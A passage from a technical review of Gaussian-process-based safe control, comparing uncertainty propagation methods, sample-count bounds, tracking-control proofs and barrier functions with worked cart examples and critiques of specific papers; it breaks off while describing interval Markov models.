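Suppose a cart should stand still but moves by the same unknown drift at every step, where the drift has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. After 25 steps the cart has moved by 25 times the drift, so its position has standard deviation 2.5. If the drift instead varied independently from step to step, the errors would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be 0.1 · √25 = 0.5.

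The constant drift is model uncertainty, and the redrawn drift is process noise. They give different position variances because the constant drift covaries with the current position. The variance of the next position is the variance of the current position, plus the variance of the drift, plus twice their covariance. At the 25th step of a constant drift, this is 5.76 + 0.01 + 0.48 = 6.25. Leaving out the covariance at every step gives 25 · 0.01 = 0.25.

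Leaving out the covariance can also exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose an input u moves the cart by u + cu, where the unknown gain error c has standard deviation 0.1. Twelve steps with u = 1 followed by twelve with u = −1 return the cart exactly to its starting point, whatever c is. A calculation that redraws c at every step gives the final position a standard deviation of 0.49.

### Propagating a mean and a variance

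The cheapest methods describe each predicted state by a normal distribution and update only its mean and variance. Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of g(x) for a normally distributed state x, on the assumption that x and g are independent:

mean = E[μ(x)] and variance = E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)].

The first variance term averages the GP's uncertainty over the possible states, and the second measures how much μ varies across them. Both have closed-form expressions for the squared exponential kernel. The method then approximates the resulting distribution as normal, although it generally isn't, and repeats the calculation for the next step.

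Linearisation is a simpler method that replaces the predicted dynamics h + μ with a straight line through the mean state m. If the line has slope a and the current state has variance s², the next state has variance a²s² + σ²(m). In the one-observation example from earlier sections (y = 1 at x = 0, λ = 0.01), suppose h is zero and the current state has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Linearisation predicts 0.99 ± 0.10 for the next state, whereas moment matching predicts 0.89 ± 0.46. Linearisation is overconfident here because it evaluates σ only at the mean state, where the measurement was taken.

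A still cruder approximation is mean-equivalent propagation, which Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) describe in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*. It sets the next variance to σ²(m) and drops the variance accumulated so far. In the drift example, the standard deviation would still be 0.1 after 25 steps.

Controllers use these variances to enforce chance constraints. If the predicted position is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, it stays below a limit with probability at least 99% when m + 2.33s is at most that limit. The chance constraint therefore becomes an ordinary constraint on the mean, with a safety margin that grows with s. The cautious predictive control of Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger combines such constraints with linearisation, and an earlier version was designed for miniature race cars. According to Scampicchio and colleagues, this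 stochastic approach is appealing because it optimises expected performance and allows unbounded noise, while robust control plans for the worst disturbance within a bounded set.

The margin guarantees the stated probability only if the predicted distribution is accurate. Prajapat, Lahr and colleagues (2024), in *Towards safe and tractable Gaussian process-based MPC*, point out that linearisation relies on a strong assumption that GP predictions at successive steps are independent. In the drift example, suppose the position after 25 steps must stay below 1.5 with probability 99%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the controller accepts plans whose mean position is at most 0.34. If the drift is constant, a plan with a mean of 0.34 has a 32% probability of taking the cart past the limit.

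Replanning reduces this problem because the controller measures the position after every step and can correct a drift long before step 25. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that such controllers often work well in practice, and replanning may be the reason. But they also note that none of these methods guarantees safety for the real system, and a correction can come too late when the machine is near a constraint and reacts slowly. The proof shows only that the constraint holds at each step separately, under the approximate distribution.

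Some researchers set fixed safety margins before operation by simulating the controlled system many times with functions drawn from the GP. Prajapat and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee holds only for the distribution of starting states and the controller parameters used in those simulations.

### Propagating sets

Koller and colleagues make no assumption about how the errors at different steps are related. They enclose all possible next states in an ellipsoid, then enclose all states that the machine can reach from that ellipsoid in another one, and so on. An ellipsoid with centre p and shape matrix Q contains the states x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1. One step with input u works as follows:

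1. Linearise h around p and treat g as constant, with value μ(p, u). This simplified model maps the ellipsoid to one with centre h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and shape matrix AQAᵀ, where A contains the derivatives of h with respect to the state.
2. Bound the error of the simplified model in each state component by βσ(p, u) + ½L'l² + L_g l. Here l is the largest distance from p to a state in the ellipsoid, L' is a Lipschitz constant of the derivative of h, and L_g is one of g. The three terms cover the GP's error at the centre, the curvature of h and the change in g away from the centre.
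3. Enclose the resulting box of errors in an ellipsoid, then enclose the sum of the two ellipsoids in a single larger one, since the sum of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid.

Because the error bound is uniform, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every ellipsoid in every plan contains the true state.

The third step contains a misprint. For n state components with error limits b₁, …, bₙ, the enclosing ellipsoid can have the shape matrix n · diag(b₁², …, bₙ²), but the paper prints the square root of this matrix. For a single component with an error limit of 2, the printed formula would give a half-width of 1.4, which is too small. The paper takes its β from Berkenkamp and colleagues, so this β also needs the correction from the previous section.

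To prove safety using the ellipsoids, Koller and colleagues assume a backup controller that keeps the machine in a known safe set once it is there. Every plan must keep its ellipsoids within the constraints and end inside that set. If the planner finds no such plan at some step, the machine continues with the previous plan and then switches to the backup controller. By induction, a machine that starts in the safe set never violates a constraint, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem allows measurement noise in the training data but no process noise.

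With a single state variable, an ellipsoid is an interval. If h(x, u) = x + u and βσ is 0.2 everywhere, the half-width r grows to (1 + L_g)r + 0.2 at every step. If g is constant, L_g is zero and r reaches 5.0 after 25 steps, which is how far a drift of 0.2 per step would carry the cart. If L_g is 0.1, r reaches about 20.

Koller and colleagues therefore add a feedback correction K(x − p) to each planned input, which pulls the state x back towards the ellipsoid's centre p. With K = −0.5 and L_g = 0.1, the half-width in the example settles at about 0.52.

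Their simulation used an inverted pendulum and an inaccurate linear prior model like those of Berkenkamp and colleagues. The controller looked for the most informative measurements from which it could still return to the safe set. In 300 iterations, it explored little with a one-step horizon, because the pendulum could move only one step outside that set. A four-step horizon gave the best results. With five steps, the final ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the safe set, which made exploration too cautious, especially while data were scarce.

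These results used the heuristic β = 2, which the theorem does not cover. With the β from the theorem, the ellipsoids would be larger and the best horizon might be shorter. The safe set was an inner approximation of the true region of attraction, which an engineer would not know for an unknown system.

Prajapat and colleagues say the method is conservative because its ellipsoids rely on Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere and because it assumes the worst value of g separately at each step. When the cart with an unknown gain goes out and back, the set method allows a gain error of +0.2 on the way out and −0.2 on the way back, although no single cart has both errors. It gives a range of ±4.8 for the final position, even though every cart returns to its starting point.

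Using a separate GP for each number of steps ahead would avoid chaining the predictions, but Prajapat and colleagues note that the function to learn is then more nonlinear and has more inputs, since it depends on the whole input sequence.

### Drawing whole functions

Prajapat and colleagues instead draw many functions from the GP posterior, discard those that leave the band μ ± βσ, and simulate the same planned inputs under every remaining function. The controller accepts a plan only if every simulated trajectory satisfies the constraints. Each trajectory uses one function throughout, so the method keeps the dependence between steps.

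A computer cannot store all the values of a drawn function, but it needs only those along the trajectory. It draws the first value from the posterior, adds it to that function's data as a noise-free measurement, and draws the next value from the updated posterior. In the one-observation example, the GP initially predicts 0.54 ± 0.84 at x = 1.1. If the value drawn for a function at x = 1 is 1.4, the prediction for that function at x = 1.1 becomes 1.38 ± 0.07. In the drift example, the first draw fixes the drift for all later steps.

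The planner starts from a guess at the best inputs and improves it repeatedly, and each change to the inputs moves the trajectories. Prajapat and colleagues keep the earlier draws across these iterations so that the functions do not change during the search. They also draw the derivatives of each function together with its values, because the optimiser needs both.

The safety proof assumes a planner that considers every function in the band. If there is initially a plan that satisfies the constraints for all of these functions and ends in a suitable terminal set, the machine can carry it out and then stay in that set, with at least the stated probability. Because the band contains infinitely many functions, the algorithm checks only a finite sample, and the theorem does not cover this approximation. The true function could violate a constraint even if every sampled function satisfies it.

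### How many draws are enough

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* closes this gap by bounding the number of draws N needed for at least one to lie, with high probability, within a tolerance ε of the true g at every input. A draw almost surely lies outside the RKHS, but it can still be uniformly close to g.

The calculation starts from the small-ball probability, the chance that a draw from the prior stays between −ε and ε everywhere, which the paper writes as exp(−φ(ε)). The true function usually lies away from the centre of the distribution, where draws are rarer. If a set of functions is symmetric about zero, a known inequality guarantees that shifting it by a function f leaves it with at least exp(−½‖f‖²) times its original probability. Here f is g − μ, and the norm is that of the posterior kernel. The paper computes an upper limit C on ½‖f‖²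 from B and the data.

Posterior draws are also at least as concentrated around μ as prior draws are around zero. A single draw therefore lies within ε of g with probability at least

p = exp(−C − φ(ε)),

and N independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − p)ᴺ. If C is certain to hold, it is enough to choose N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p). With sub-Gaussian noise, C itself may fail, so the paper reserves half of δ for that case.

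In the constant-drift example, a drift c has RKHS norm |c|/0.1, so B = 2 allows drifts up to 0.2. Before any data, C is B²/2 = 2. For ε = 0.01, the small-ball probability is 0.080, and multiplying it by exp(−2) gives p = 0.0108. The actual probability that a draw lies within 0.01 of a drift of 0.2 is 0.0109, so the inequality is nearly tight here. For δ = 0.01, the controller needs 425 draws, but with B = 4 it would need about 172,000.

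The paper's lemma omits the square on the norm, although the proof of the theorem uses the square. Without it, 155 draws would seem enough in this example, but the chance that none of them is close to a drift of 0.2 would be 18% instead of 1%.

For functions that vary with the state, N can grow extremely quickly as ε shrinks. With a Matérn kernel and d inputs, the known upper limit on φ(ε) is proportional to (1/ε)^(d/ν). For five inputs and ν = 5/2, halving ε makes this limit four times as large, which could turn a factor of 1,000 in the number of draws into a factor of a trillion. Growth is much slower with the squared exponential kernel. If g has several components, the same draw must be close in all of them, and if the components are independent, their probabilities multiply. Three independent drifts would raise the 425 draws to about 3.7 million.

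### From a close draw to a reachable set

If one drawn function is within ε of g, its simulated trajectory stays near the true one. The paper surrounds every simulated state with a ball to cover the remaining error. When the unknown part enters the state directly, the radius after k steps is

(ε + w̄)(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹),

where w̄ is a hard limit on the process noise and L is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics. With probability at least 1 − δ, the union of these balls contains the true state at every step.

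The two cart examples show when this helps. The table compares the predicted ranges of the final position, with B = 2 and no process noise. Here the third method uses 425 draws and ε = 0.01.

| Method | Constant drift, 25 steps | Unknown gain, 12 steps out and 12 back |
|---|---|---|
| Variance with independent steps, two standard deviations | ±1.0 | ±0.98 |
| Sets | ±5.0 | ±4.8 |
| Drawn functions | about ±7.6 | ±0.24 |
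| True range for functions within the norm bound | ±5.0 | 0 |

With a constant drift, drawing functions gives a wider range than propagating sets because some of the 425 draws have drifts well beyond 0.2. Discarding draws outside the band, as in the 2024 method, would remove this extra width. With the unknown gain, the cart returns to the start under every drawn function, so only the small balls remain.

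The paper compared the method with the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues on a simulated car changing lanes. The GPs learned how heading and steering angle affect the car's motion from 45 noise-free measurements. The sampled sets covered all 51 steps of the manoeuvre, about three seconds, with 99% confidence. They became tighter as the number of draws rose from 200 to 20,000 and then 20 million, and with enough draws they fitted between the track limits. The ellipsoids grew exponentially and became too large to compute beyond 14 steps, or less than one second.

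Part of this advantage comes from the norm the paper uses to measure distance. The norm is suited to the car and its feedback controller and reduces L to 1.0016, so the ball after 51 steps is only about 53 times as large as after one. With L = 1.2, it would be about 55,000 times as large. The process noise limit was also tiny, at 10⁻⁶. A larger limit would widen the sets no matter how many functions the controller drew, because more draws reduce only ε.

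The 99% in this simulation depends partly on an estimate. The known bounds on φ contain unspecified constants, so the paper estimated the small-ball probability by counting how many posterior draws stayed within ε of the mean. This count takes the data into account, but the proof needs a lower bound on the probability, and an estimate can be too high.

### Discarding draws during operation

A controller is recursively feasible if finding a safe plan at one step guarantees that it can find another at the next. This is difficult to prove when the controller plans with functions sampled from the Gaussian process, because all simulated trajectories restart from the measured state after the machine moves, and some may then violate a constraint they previously satisfied.

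*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* solves this by discarding functions. After each step, the controller compares each function's old and new predictions for the same planned inputs, and permanently removes the function if they differ by more than a calculated limit. The predictions of a function within ε of g never differ by that much, so at least one such function always remains. The constraints already include a margin for smaller differences, so the rest of the old plan still satisfies them for the remaining functions.

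In the drift example with ε = 0.01 and no process noise, one step removes every draw that differs from the true drift by more than 0.01. The predicted spread over the next 25 steps then falls from ±7.6 to at most ±0.5 around the true position, including the balls.

By the resulting theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the controller always finds a plan and never violates a constraint. The theorem assumes that a plan exists at the start and that, for all drawn functions, a known input keeps the state inside the same terminal set. Under further conditions on the cost, the state also converges to a region around the target, and the size of this region depends on ε and w̄.

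To demonstrate this, the paper stabilised a simulated pendulum with 36 training points, a tolerance of 0.002 and a stated safety of 99.9%. The formula required only 70 draws because each draw had an estimated 9.4% chance of being close enough. The pendulum reached the upright position without violating a constraint, but one successful trajectory is weak evidence that the failure rate is as low as 0.1%. The terminal set came from a separate sample of 100 functions, linearised around the upright position, so the simulation met the assumption about that set only approximately. Each optimisation step took 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, while the pendulum's time step was 15 milliseconds, so the controller would have to be about seven times faster to run in real time.

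### A worst-case count for reinforcement learning

In May 2026, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to learning a policy over many episodes, in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They draw M functions from the prior once, before training. As data arrive, they clip each function to the current error band, which cannot move a function further from g as long as the band is valid. Every new policy must satisfy the safety constraint under all M clipped functions, with an extra margin for the tolerance ζ. For m state components, at least one draw is close to g with probability at least 1 − δ if

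M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

Vignola and colleagues call this a worst-case bound because it must hold for every function that the norm bound allows, including those where draws are rarest. In the drift example, 56 draws would be enough if the true drift were zero, but the formula requires 425 because the drift could be 0.2. The count is also computed without using data. Vignola and colleagues say that the bound can be large, but that a formal guarantee for such a general class of functions requires it.

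A usable safety margin needs a much smaller tolerance ζ than the 0.01 in the drift example, and therefore far more draws. The algorithm's margin is ζ√m T²c/s, where m is the number of state components, T is the number of steps per episode, c is the maximum cost per step and s is the standard deviation of the process noise. With m = 2, T = 100, c = 1 and s = 0.1, the total cost can reach 100, and keeping the margin down to 1 requires a ζ of about 0.000007. Even if the unknown part is only two constant drifts with standard deviation 0.1 and B = 2, the controller then needs about 80 billion draws.

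Far fewer draws are enough if the true function comes from the same distribution as the drawn ones, as scenario optimisation assumes. For a plan fixed in advance, the true trajectory is then as likely as any simulated one to come closest to violating a given constraint. If 99 simulated trajectories satisfy that constraint, the true one violates it with probability at most 1%, averaged over the draws and the true function. This holds however complicated the functions are, but a plan optimised against the draws needs more of them. Vignola and colleagues do not assume this shared distribution, and their number of draws is enough even for a fixed true function that is unlikely under the prior.

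Their guarantee uses a weaker definition of safety than those of the predictive controllers above, because it limits the expected total cost of an episode, not the cost of every trajectory. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.05, a policy that crashes in 5% of episodes satisfies the constraint.

In the simulations, Vignola and colleagues used 30 draws for a pendulum and a cart-pole. With two state components and δ = 0.01, 30 draws can satisfy the formula only if B is below 1.4, even with a very large tolerance. They chose 30 to match the amount of computation used by an earlier method, and report that it was enough in practice. Over five random seeds, their algorithm stayed within the constraint's limit throughout training on both tasks. A version that enforced the constraint only under the posterior mean exceeded the limit on both.

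The main simulations also redrew the model's error independently at every step, like the cart that gets a new drift each time. Vignola and colleagues state that their theory does not cover this shortcut. They compared it with two methods that use consistent functions. The shortcut and the functions drawn once from the prior produced no violations. With functions redrawn from the posterior for each episode, the cart-pole exceeded its limit of 1.5 by about 0.006 on average. Rewards were similar for all three methods. The shortcut showed no sign of harm on these two tasks, but five seeds are too few to detect a rare failure.

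## Proofs of stability and tracking for controllers that cancel learned dynamics

When a controller predicts many steps ahead, the model's errors accumulate. A tracking controller continually measures the system's deviation from a reference trajectory and acts to reduce it, so the effect of old errors fades. Proofs for such controllers mostly use continuous time, where a dot over a variable denotes its rate of change.

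### Feedback linearisation and the ultimate bound

Suppose a cart's position follows ẋ = g(x) + u, with g unknown, and the cart should follow a reference x_d(t). Feedback linearisation chooses the input

u = −μ(x) + ẋ_d − ke, with e = x − x_d.

The term −μ(x) cancels the GP's estimate of g, ẋ_d moves the cart along with the reference, and −ke is linear feedback with gain k. Substituting this input gives

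ė = −ke + Δ, with Δ = g(x) − μ(x),

so only the model error Δ drives the tracking error. If |Δ| ≤ η, the Lyapunov function V = e²/2 changes at the rate

V̇ = −ke² + eΔ ≤ −|e|(k|e| − η).

V therefore decreases whenever |e| exceeds the ultimate bound η/k. For η = 0.5 and k = 5, the bound is 0.1, and an initial error of 1 shrinks to at most 0.106 within one second. No smaller ultimate bound can be proved from this information, because a constant model error of 0.5 makes the cart settle exactly 0.1 from the reference.

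η comes from a uniform error bound, so the tracking guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run, however long it is. The proof assumes no process noise, but a bounded disturbance would just add its bound to η.

### A model error that depends on the state

In most machines, a force changes the acceleration, so the dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = g(x) + u, where x₁ is position and x₂ is velocity. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* combines the position error e₁ and velocity error e₂ into a filtered error r = λe₁ + e₂ with λ > 0. The input u = −μ(x) + ẍ_d − λe₂ − kr then gives ṙ = −kr + g(x) − μ(x), which has the same form as the scalar equation. The paper uses the error bound η(x) = βσ(x) + γ from its prior-based theorem, so V = r²/2 decreases wherever k|r| > η(x).

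The theorem states a bound of η(x)/(k√(λ² + 1)) on the length of the error vector (e₁, e₂), but the proof bounds only r. If the model error is constant and equal to η, the machine settles at e₁ = η/(λk) and e₂ = 0. This error is 41% larger than the stated bound for λ = 1 and about ten times the bound for λ = 0.1. For constant η, the correct bounds in the limit are |r| ≤ η/k, |e₁| ≤ η/(λk) and |e₂| ≤ 2η/k.

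When η varies with the state, r also takes time to adjust. If k = 5 and the machine moves from a region with η = 2 into one with η = 0.5, |r| may be 0.4 on entry and can still be 0.21 after 0.2 seconds, although the local limit is 0.1.

The paper's first simulation used a system with one position and one velocity. The reference swung between −2 and 2, but the training data covered only positions from 0 to 3. The computed error bound was small near the data and large elsewhere, and the actual error rose where the bound was large. The paper calls the bound rather conservative.

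The other simulation used a two-joint robot arm, a gain of 7, and 81 training points in a box filling about 1% of the volume of the four-dimensional state set. Far outside the box, σ returns to its prior value, and with β at about 13, the limit on |r| is nearly twice that value. The joints converged to their sinusoidal references, and the paper concludes that the arm stays within a computed part of its workspace after a transient phase. It does not report a count of violations over repeated runs.

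The proof also assumes exact state measurements and independent noise on the measured acceleration. But engineers often compute acceleration from differences between successive velocity readings. Consecutive differences share a reading, so their errors are correlated.

### Proving that the state stays where the bound holds

The prior-based error bound holds only on a compact (closed and bounded) set of states. The proof can therefore use the bound only while the state stays in that set, but showing that the state stays there requires the bound. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* takes the set as given and does not resolve this circularity.

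A first-exit argument can show that the state stays in the region where the model error bound holds. In the scalar case, suppose the bound covers every position within ρ of the reference, and let η be its largest value there. If |e(0)| and η/k are both below ρ, then |e| never reaches ρ, because the bound would hold until the first time it did and would keep |e| below ρ. The engineer has to fix ρ before computing η, since η can grow as a larger set includes states farther from the data. With the usual kernels, a large enough ρ always works, because σ never exceeds its prior value and β grows very slowly with the size of the set.

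*Feedback Linearization based on Gaussian Processes with event-triggered Online Learning* (Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) avoids a circular argument by assuming that g is bounded everywhere. The model error is then at most some finite c at every state, so the tracking error must end up in a bounded region whether or not the GP bound holds. The proof then applies the GP bound inside that region to show that the tracking error ends up within a smaller radius. The assumption excludes forces that grow without limit, such as that of an ideal spring. To compute the final radius, the engineer would also need a value for c, because the paper's β depends on the size of the first region, which depends on c.

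Beckers, Kulić and Hirche (2018), in *Stable Gaussian Process based Tracking Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems*, argue in the opposite order. They use the GP error bound to show that the state is bounded, then conclude that a suitable compact set must exist. As written, this is circular because the error bound requires that set from the start. A first-exit argument would fix the proof if the tracking error fits inside a set chosen beforehand.

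The self-normalised bound from the earlier proofs avoids the problem because it holds at every input, not just on a compact set. However, it requires g to have a finite norm over the whole state space. Under a squared exponential kernel, functions with finite norm decay to zero far from the origin, but the gravity torque on a joint varies like the sine of its angle and does not decay.

The sine does not belong to this space even on a limited range of angles, because functions in the space are analytic and their values on any interval determine them everywhere. Such kernels can approximate any continuous function on a compact set, which is why Beckers and colleagues regard their norm assumption as unrestrictive, but a function that the space can approximate need not belong to it. Umlauft and Hirche avoided the issue in their simulation by replacing a pendulum-like system with a GP mean fitted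 to it, since a posterior mean always has a finite norm.

### Taking a measurement when the proof needs one

A fixed dataset leaves a fixed ultimate bound. Umlauft and Hirche therefore update the GP while the controller runs, but only when the Lyapunov argument is about to fail. With the error bound βσ(x), V is certain to fall as long as βσ(x) < k|r|. The controller takes a new data point when

βσ(x) ≥ k|r|.

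If the measurement has no noise, σ drops to zero at the current state and V continues to fall. A smaller tracking error makes the rule stricter, so the model becomes most accurate around the reference. The tracking error converges to zero.

The theorem guarantees this result with probability 1 − δ, using β from the 2010 bandit theorem. Without measurement noise, that β is infinite because it contains the information gain. However, the error for noise-free data is at most Bσ(x) with certainty, so β can be set to B. This simpler choice makes the result certain and removes the need for a compact set. The paper's remark that a fraction δ of all plants fails to converge is wrong, because nothing in the problem is random without noise.

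With noise, a single measurement guarantees only that σ falls below the noise standard deviation √λ. The controller stops collecting data once the error is small, and |r| ends within about β√λ/k, which is 0.14 for β = 7, √λ = 0.1 and k = 5.

In the simulation, the state followed a circle of radius 1 for 100 time units with k = 1 and almost no noise. The event rule stored 51 points, while a controller that added a point every 0.5 time units stored 200. The tracking error fell roughly exponentially until it reached a numerical limit. The controller with regular updates often violated βσ(x) < k|r|, so the proof did not cover it. The simulation used a fixed β of 7 instead of a computed value, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't test its guarantee.

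The controller may delete old points to save computation. In the noise-free case, the proof holds even with one stored point, because Bσ(x) bounds the error for any subset of the data. But keeping only one point requires very frequent measurements. With the kernel from the simulation, σ grows by about 1 per unit of distance from that point, so at |r| = 0.01 the controller needs about 700 measurements per time unit.

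This example also contradicts the paper's claim of a fixed minimum time between events. The proof assumes that σ changes no faster than a multiple of the change in r. A machine that follows a moving reference perfectly keeps r at zero, but it still moves away from its last data point. The time between events is always positive, but it can shrink towards zero along with the error.

These results also require the input effect b(x) in ẋ₂ = g(x) + b(x)u to be known. If b is unknown, the measurements give only the sum g + bu, which many pairs of functions g and b can produce. For this case, Umlauft and Hirche prove that the error stays bounded for all gains above some critical value, but computing that value requires further knowledge.

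### Robot arms and other Lagrangian systems

In a robot arm, each joint's motion affects the torques on the others. Such systems are called Lagrangian, and their equations have the form

H(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q) = u + f(q, q̇, q̈).

Here q contains the joint angles, H the inertia, C the velocity-dependent forces, G gravity and f unknown effects such as friction. Computed torque control uses estimates of H, C and G to calculate the torques for the desired motion and adds feedback on the position and velocity errors. Beckers and colleagues add a GP that learns the remaining torque, with one output per joint. The feedback gains increase with the GP's variance, so the arm is stiff only where the model is uncertain. Their earlier conference version required bounds on the true inertia, whereas the later one requires bounds only on the estimated inertia.

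The Lyapunov function resembles the arm's energy, with the velocity error as kinetic energy and the position error as energy stored in a spring. A small product of the two errors is added, because velocity feedback alone would not make V fall when the arm stands still in the wrong place. If the model error is at most Δ̄, the proof arrives at V̇ ≤ −ξV + ϱ, where ξ > 0 and ϱ is proportional to Δ̄². The error therefore shrinks exponentially to a ball whose radius is proportional to Δ̄. (The paper says that the radius depends on Δ̄ quadratically, but its own formula takes the square root of ϱ.)

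However, the proof omits a term from the derivative of V. The stored energy in V depends on the position gain, which the proof treats as constant even though it changes along a moving reference. The missing term is zero if the position gain is constant or the target is fixed. In general it matters, because a periodically changing position gain can add energy to an oscillation. Strong damping or slowly varying gains would limit the effect.

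In the paper's simulation of a two-link arm, the estimated masses and lengths were off by 10%, and the GP was trained on 576 points.

| | Computed torque without GP | With GP, fixed gains | With GP, variable gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position gain | 10 | 7.01 | 7.01–9.38 |
| Velocity gain | 10 | 6.06 | 6.06–9.38 |
| Largest position error | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.082 |
| Largest velocity error | 0.238 | 0.123 | 0.100 |

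Learning the missing torque more than halved the largest position error, even with lower gains. Raising the gains outside the training region reduced that error further. The comparison does not test the ball's radius or its stated probability.

### Gaps in the training data

For a given gain, the ultimate bound depends on how far the machine's state is from the training data. *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control* (Lederer, Capone and colleagues, 2020) measures this distance with the M-fill distance, the radius φ of the smallest ball around a state that contains M training points. The paper uses φ to bound σ, and thus the uncertain part of V̇.

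Suppose the scalar cart has k = 5 and β = 5, the kernel is squared exponential with amplitude and lengthscale 1, the noise variance is 0.01, M = 20, and γ is ignored. If every state the cart visits has 20 points within φ = 0.1, σ is at most 0.10 and the ultimate bound is 0.10. The bound rises to 0.47 for φ = 0.5 and to 0.80 for φ = 1. For the theorem to guarantee an error within 0.2, the 20 points must lie within about 0.2 of each state.

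If the input effect b is also unknown, the inputs in the training data matter as much as the states. Points with small inputs provide information mainly about g, so learning b requires points with larger inputs. If all inputs equal 1, the data determine only the sum g + b. The standard deviation of g then cannot fall below 0.71 when both prior amplitudes are 1, however dense the data. The paper therefore counts only points whose inputs lie in a suitable range.

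Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, derive a time-varying error bound that depends on the data density along the reference. A single ultimate bound for the whole state space must instead account for the largest gap in the data, even if the reference never goes near it. The paper considers linear systems with an unknown nonlinearity that acts through the input. The GP is retrained offline after each episode, so the next one starts with denser data. If the density grows without limit, a finite number of episodes guarantees any chosen positive bound on the tracking error. This guarantee covers noisy data, unlike the result for event-triggered learning.

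A rough calculation for the scalar cart shows why repetition helps. Suppose there is no noise, β is 5, and the last episode left a data point within φ of every point on the reference. If the new tracking error is at most ē, the cart is always within φ + ē of a data point, and σ is no larger than that distance. Hence ē ≤ β(φ + ē)/k, which gives ē ≤ βφ/(k − β). With k = 15, this error bound halves in every episode, but with k = 10 it does not shrink. With noise, halving σ also requires about four times as many nearby measurements.

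### The price of high gain

Judging by the formula η/k alone, a large enough gain can make up for any model. Umlauft and Hirche defend their fixed β on this basis, arguing that β always appears in a ratio with the gain, so the designer can compensate for errors in β by choosing k. But an engineer who does not know β cannot tell how large k must be, and a high gain has drawbacks that the proof leaves out.

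Suppose the scalar cart has η = 0.5 and its position sensor can be wrong by up to 0.02. Feedback multiplies that error by k. The table also shows 2/k, the longest time the controller can hold its feedback constant between measurements before the loop becomes unstable.

| Gain k | Ultimate bound with sensor error | Input caused by sensor error | Feedback input for e = 1 | Longest sampling interval |
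|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 s |
| 50 | 0.030 | 1 | 50 | 0.04 s |
| 500 | 0.021 | 10 | 500 | 0.004 s |

Raising the gain k keeps increasing the inputs, but the error bound never falls below the sensor error. If the motor cannot deliver those inputs, the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes they are unlimited. Beckers and colleagues also point out that low gains make it safer to work near a robot. Better data avoid these problems. Reducing η to 0.05 at k = 5 gives the same bound of 0.030 as raising k to 50.

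### Control barrier functions

An ultimate bound guarantees that the machine stays near a reference, but many safety constraints only require it to stay out of certain states. A control barrier function ψ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If the controller ensures that ψ̇ ≥ −αψ at all times for some α > 0, then ψ(t) is at least ψ(0)exp(−αt), so the machine never crosses the boundary.

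For the cart with ẋ = g(x) + u and the limit x ≤ 1, take ψ = 1 − x. The condition becomes u ≤ α(1 − x) − g(x). Since g is unknown, the controller uses the worst case within the GP band:

u ≤ α(1 − x) − μ(x) − βσ(x).

It applies the input closest to the tracking controller's output among those that satisfy this constraint. The uncertainty tightens the constraint by βσ, or by βσ times the slope of ψ for a general ψ. With α = 1, x = 0.8 and μ = 0.3, a perfect model permits any input up to −0.1. If βσ is 0.5, the limit is −0.6. If βσ is 1.0, the limit is −1.1, and a motor that cannot go below −1 has no permitted input. The optimisation is then infeasible and the certificate no longer applies, even though the cart may still be safe.

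An unknown input effect b can make the problem infeasible even with an unlimited motor, because a stronger input also has a more uncertain effect. Suppose the band for g is 0 ± 0.2 and the band for b is 1 ± 1.5. The band for b includes negative values, so braking might accelerate the cart, and no input passes at the limit x = 1. Zero input is the best choice, but it passes only up to x = 0.8, and the drift of up to 0.2 can carry the cart past that point.

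At x = 0.3, however, all inputs from −1 to 0.2 pass, and the controller can use them to learn about b. An input close to zero is always the most cautious choice in this example, but it provides almost no information about b. If trials at x = 0.3 narrow the band for b to 1 ± 0.3, any braking input of strength 0.29 or more passes even at x = 1. Work from 2025 uses exploration methods from bandit problems to restore feasibility. The exploration has to start early, because once no input passes, the controller has no certified way to gather data.

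A barrier condition also keeps the state in the compact set where the GP bound holds, provided that the safe set is bounded, the bound covers all of it, and the optimisation remains feasible.

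## Certificates computed on a finite Markov model

A Lyapunov or barrier function certifies one property of one system and has to be found first, a search that a finite model avoids. If a model has finitely many states and known bounds on the probabilities of moving between them, a standard algorithm can compute how likely it is to stay safe, or to reach region A while avoiding region B. The proof only has to show, once for all systems, that the finite model covers everything the real system can do.

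Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) built a finite Markov model from GPs in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. They believe their method was the first of this type that does not assume known dynamics. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) extended it to a wider range of tasks in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*. Both papers use an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model with actions in which each transition probability is known only to lie in an interval.

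### From cells to transition intervals

The systems in both papers follow x(k+1) = f(x(k), a), where f is unknown and a comes from a finite list of actions. There is no process noise, and only the measurements of the next state are noisy. The training data must contain the exact state in which each transition started, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation in practice. They fit one GP per state component and action, then build the IMDP in four steps:

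1. Divide the safe set X into cells, usually small squares. Each cell becomes a state of the model. Everything outside X becomes one unsafe state that the model never leaves.
2. For each cell q and action, enclose the image of q, which is the set of next states that the posterior mean predicts from points in q. The mean is nonlinear, so a search splits the cell into smaller and smaller boxes until the limits are tight. The same search bounds the largest σ in the cell.
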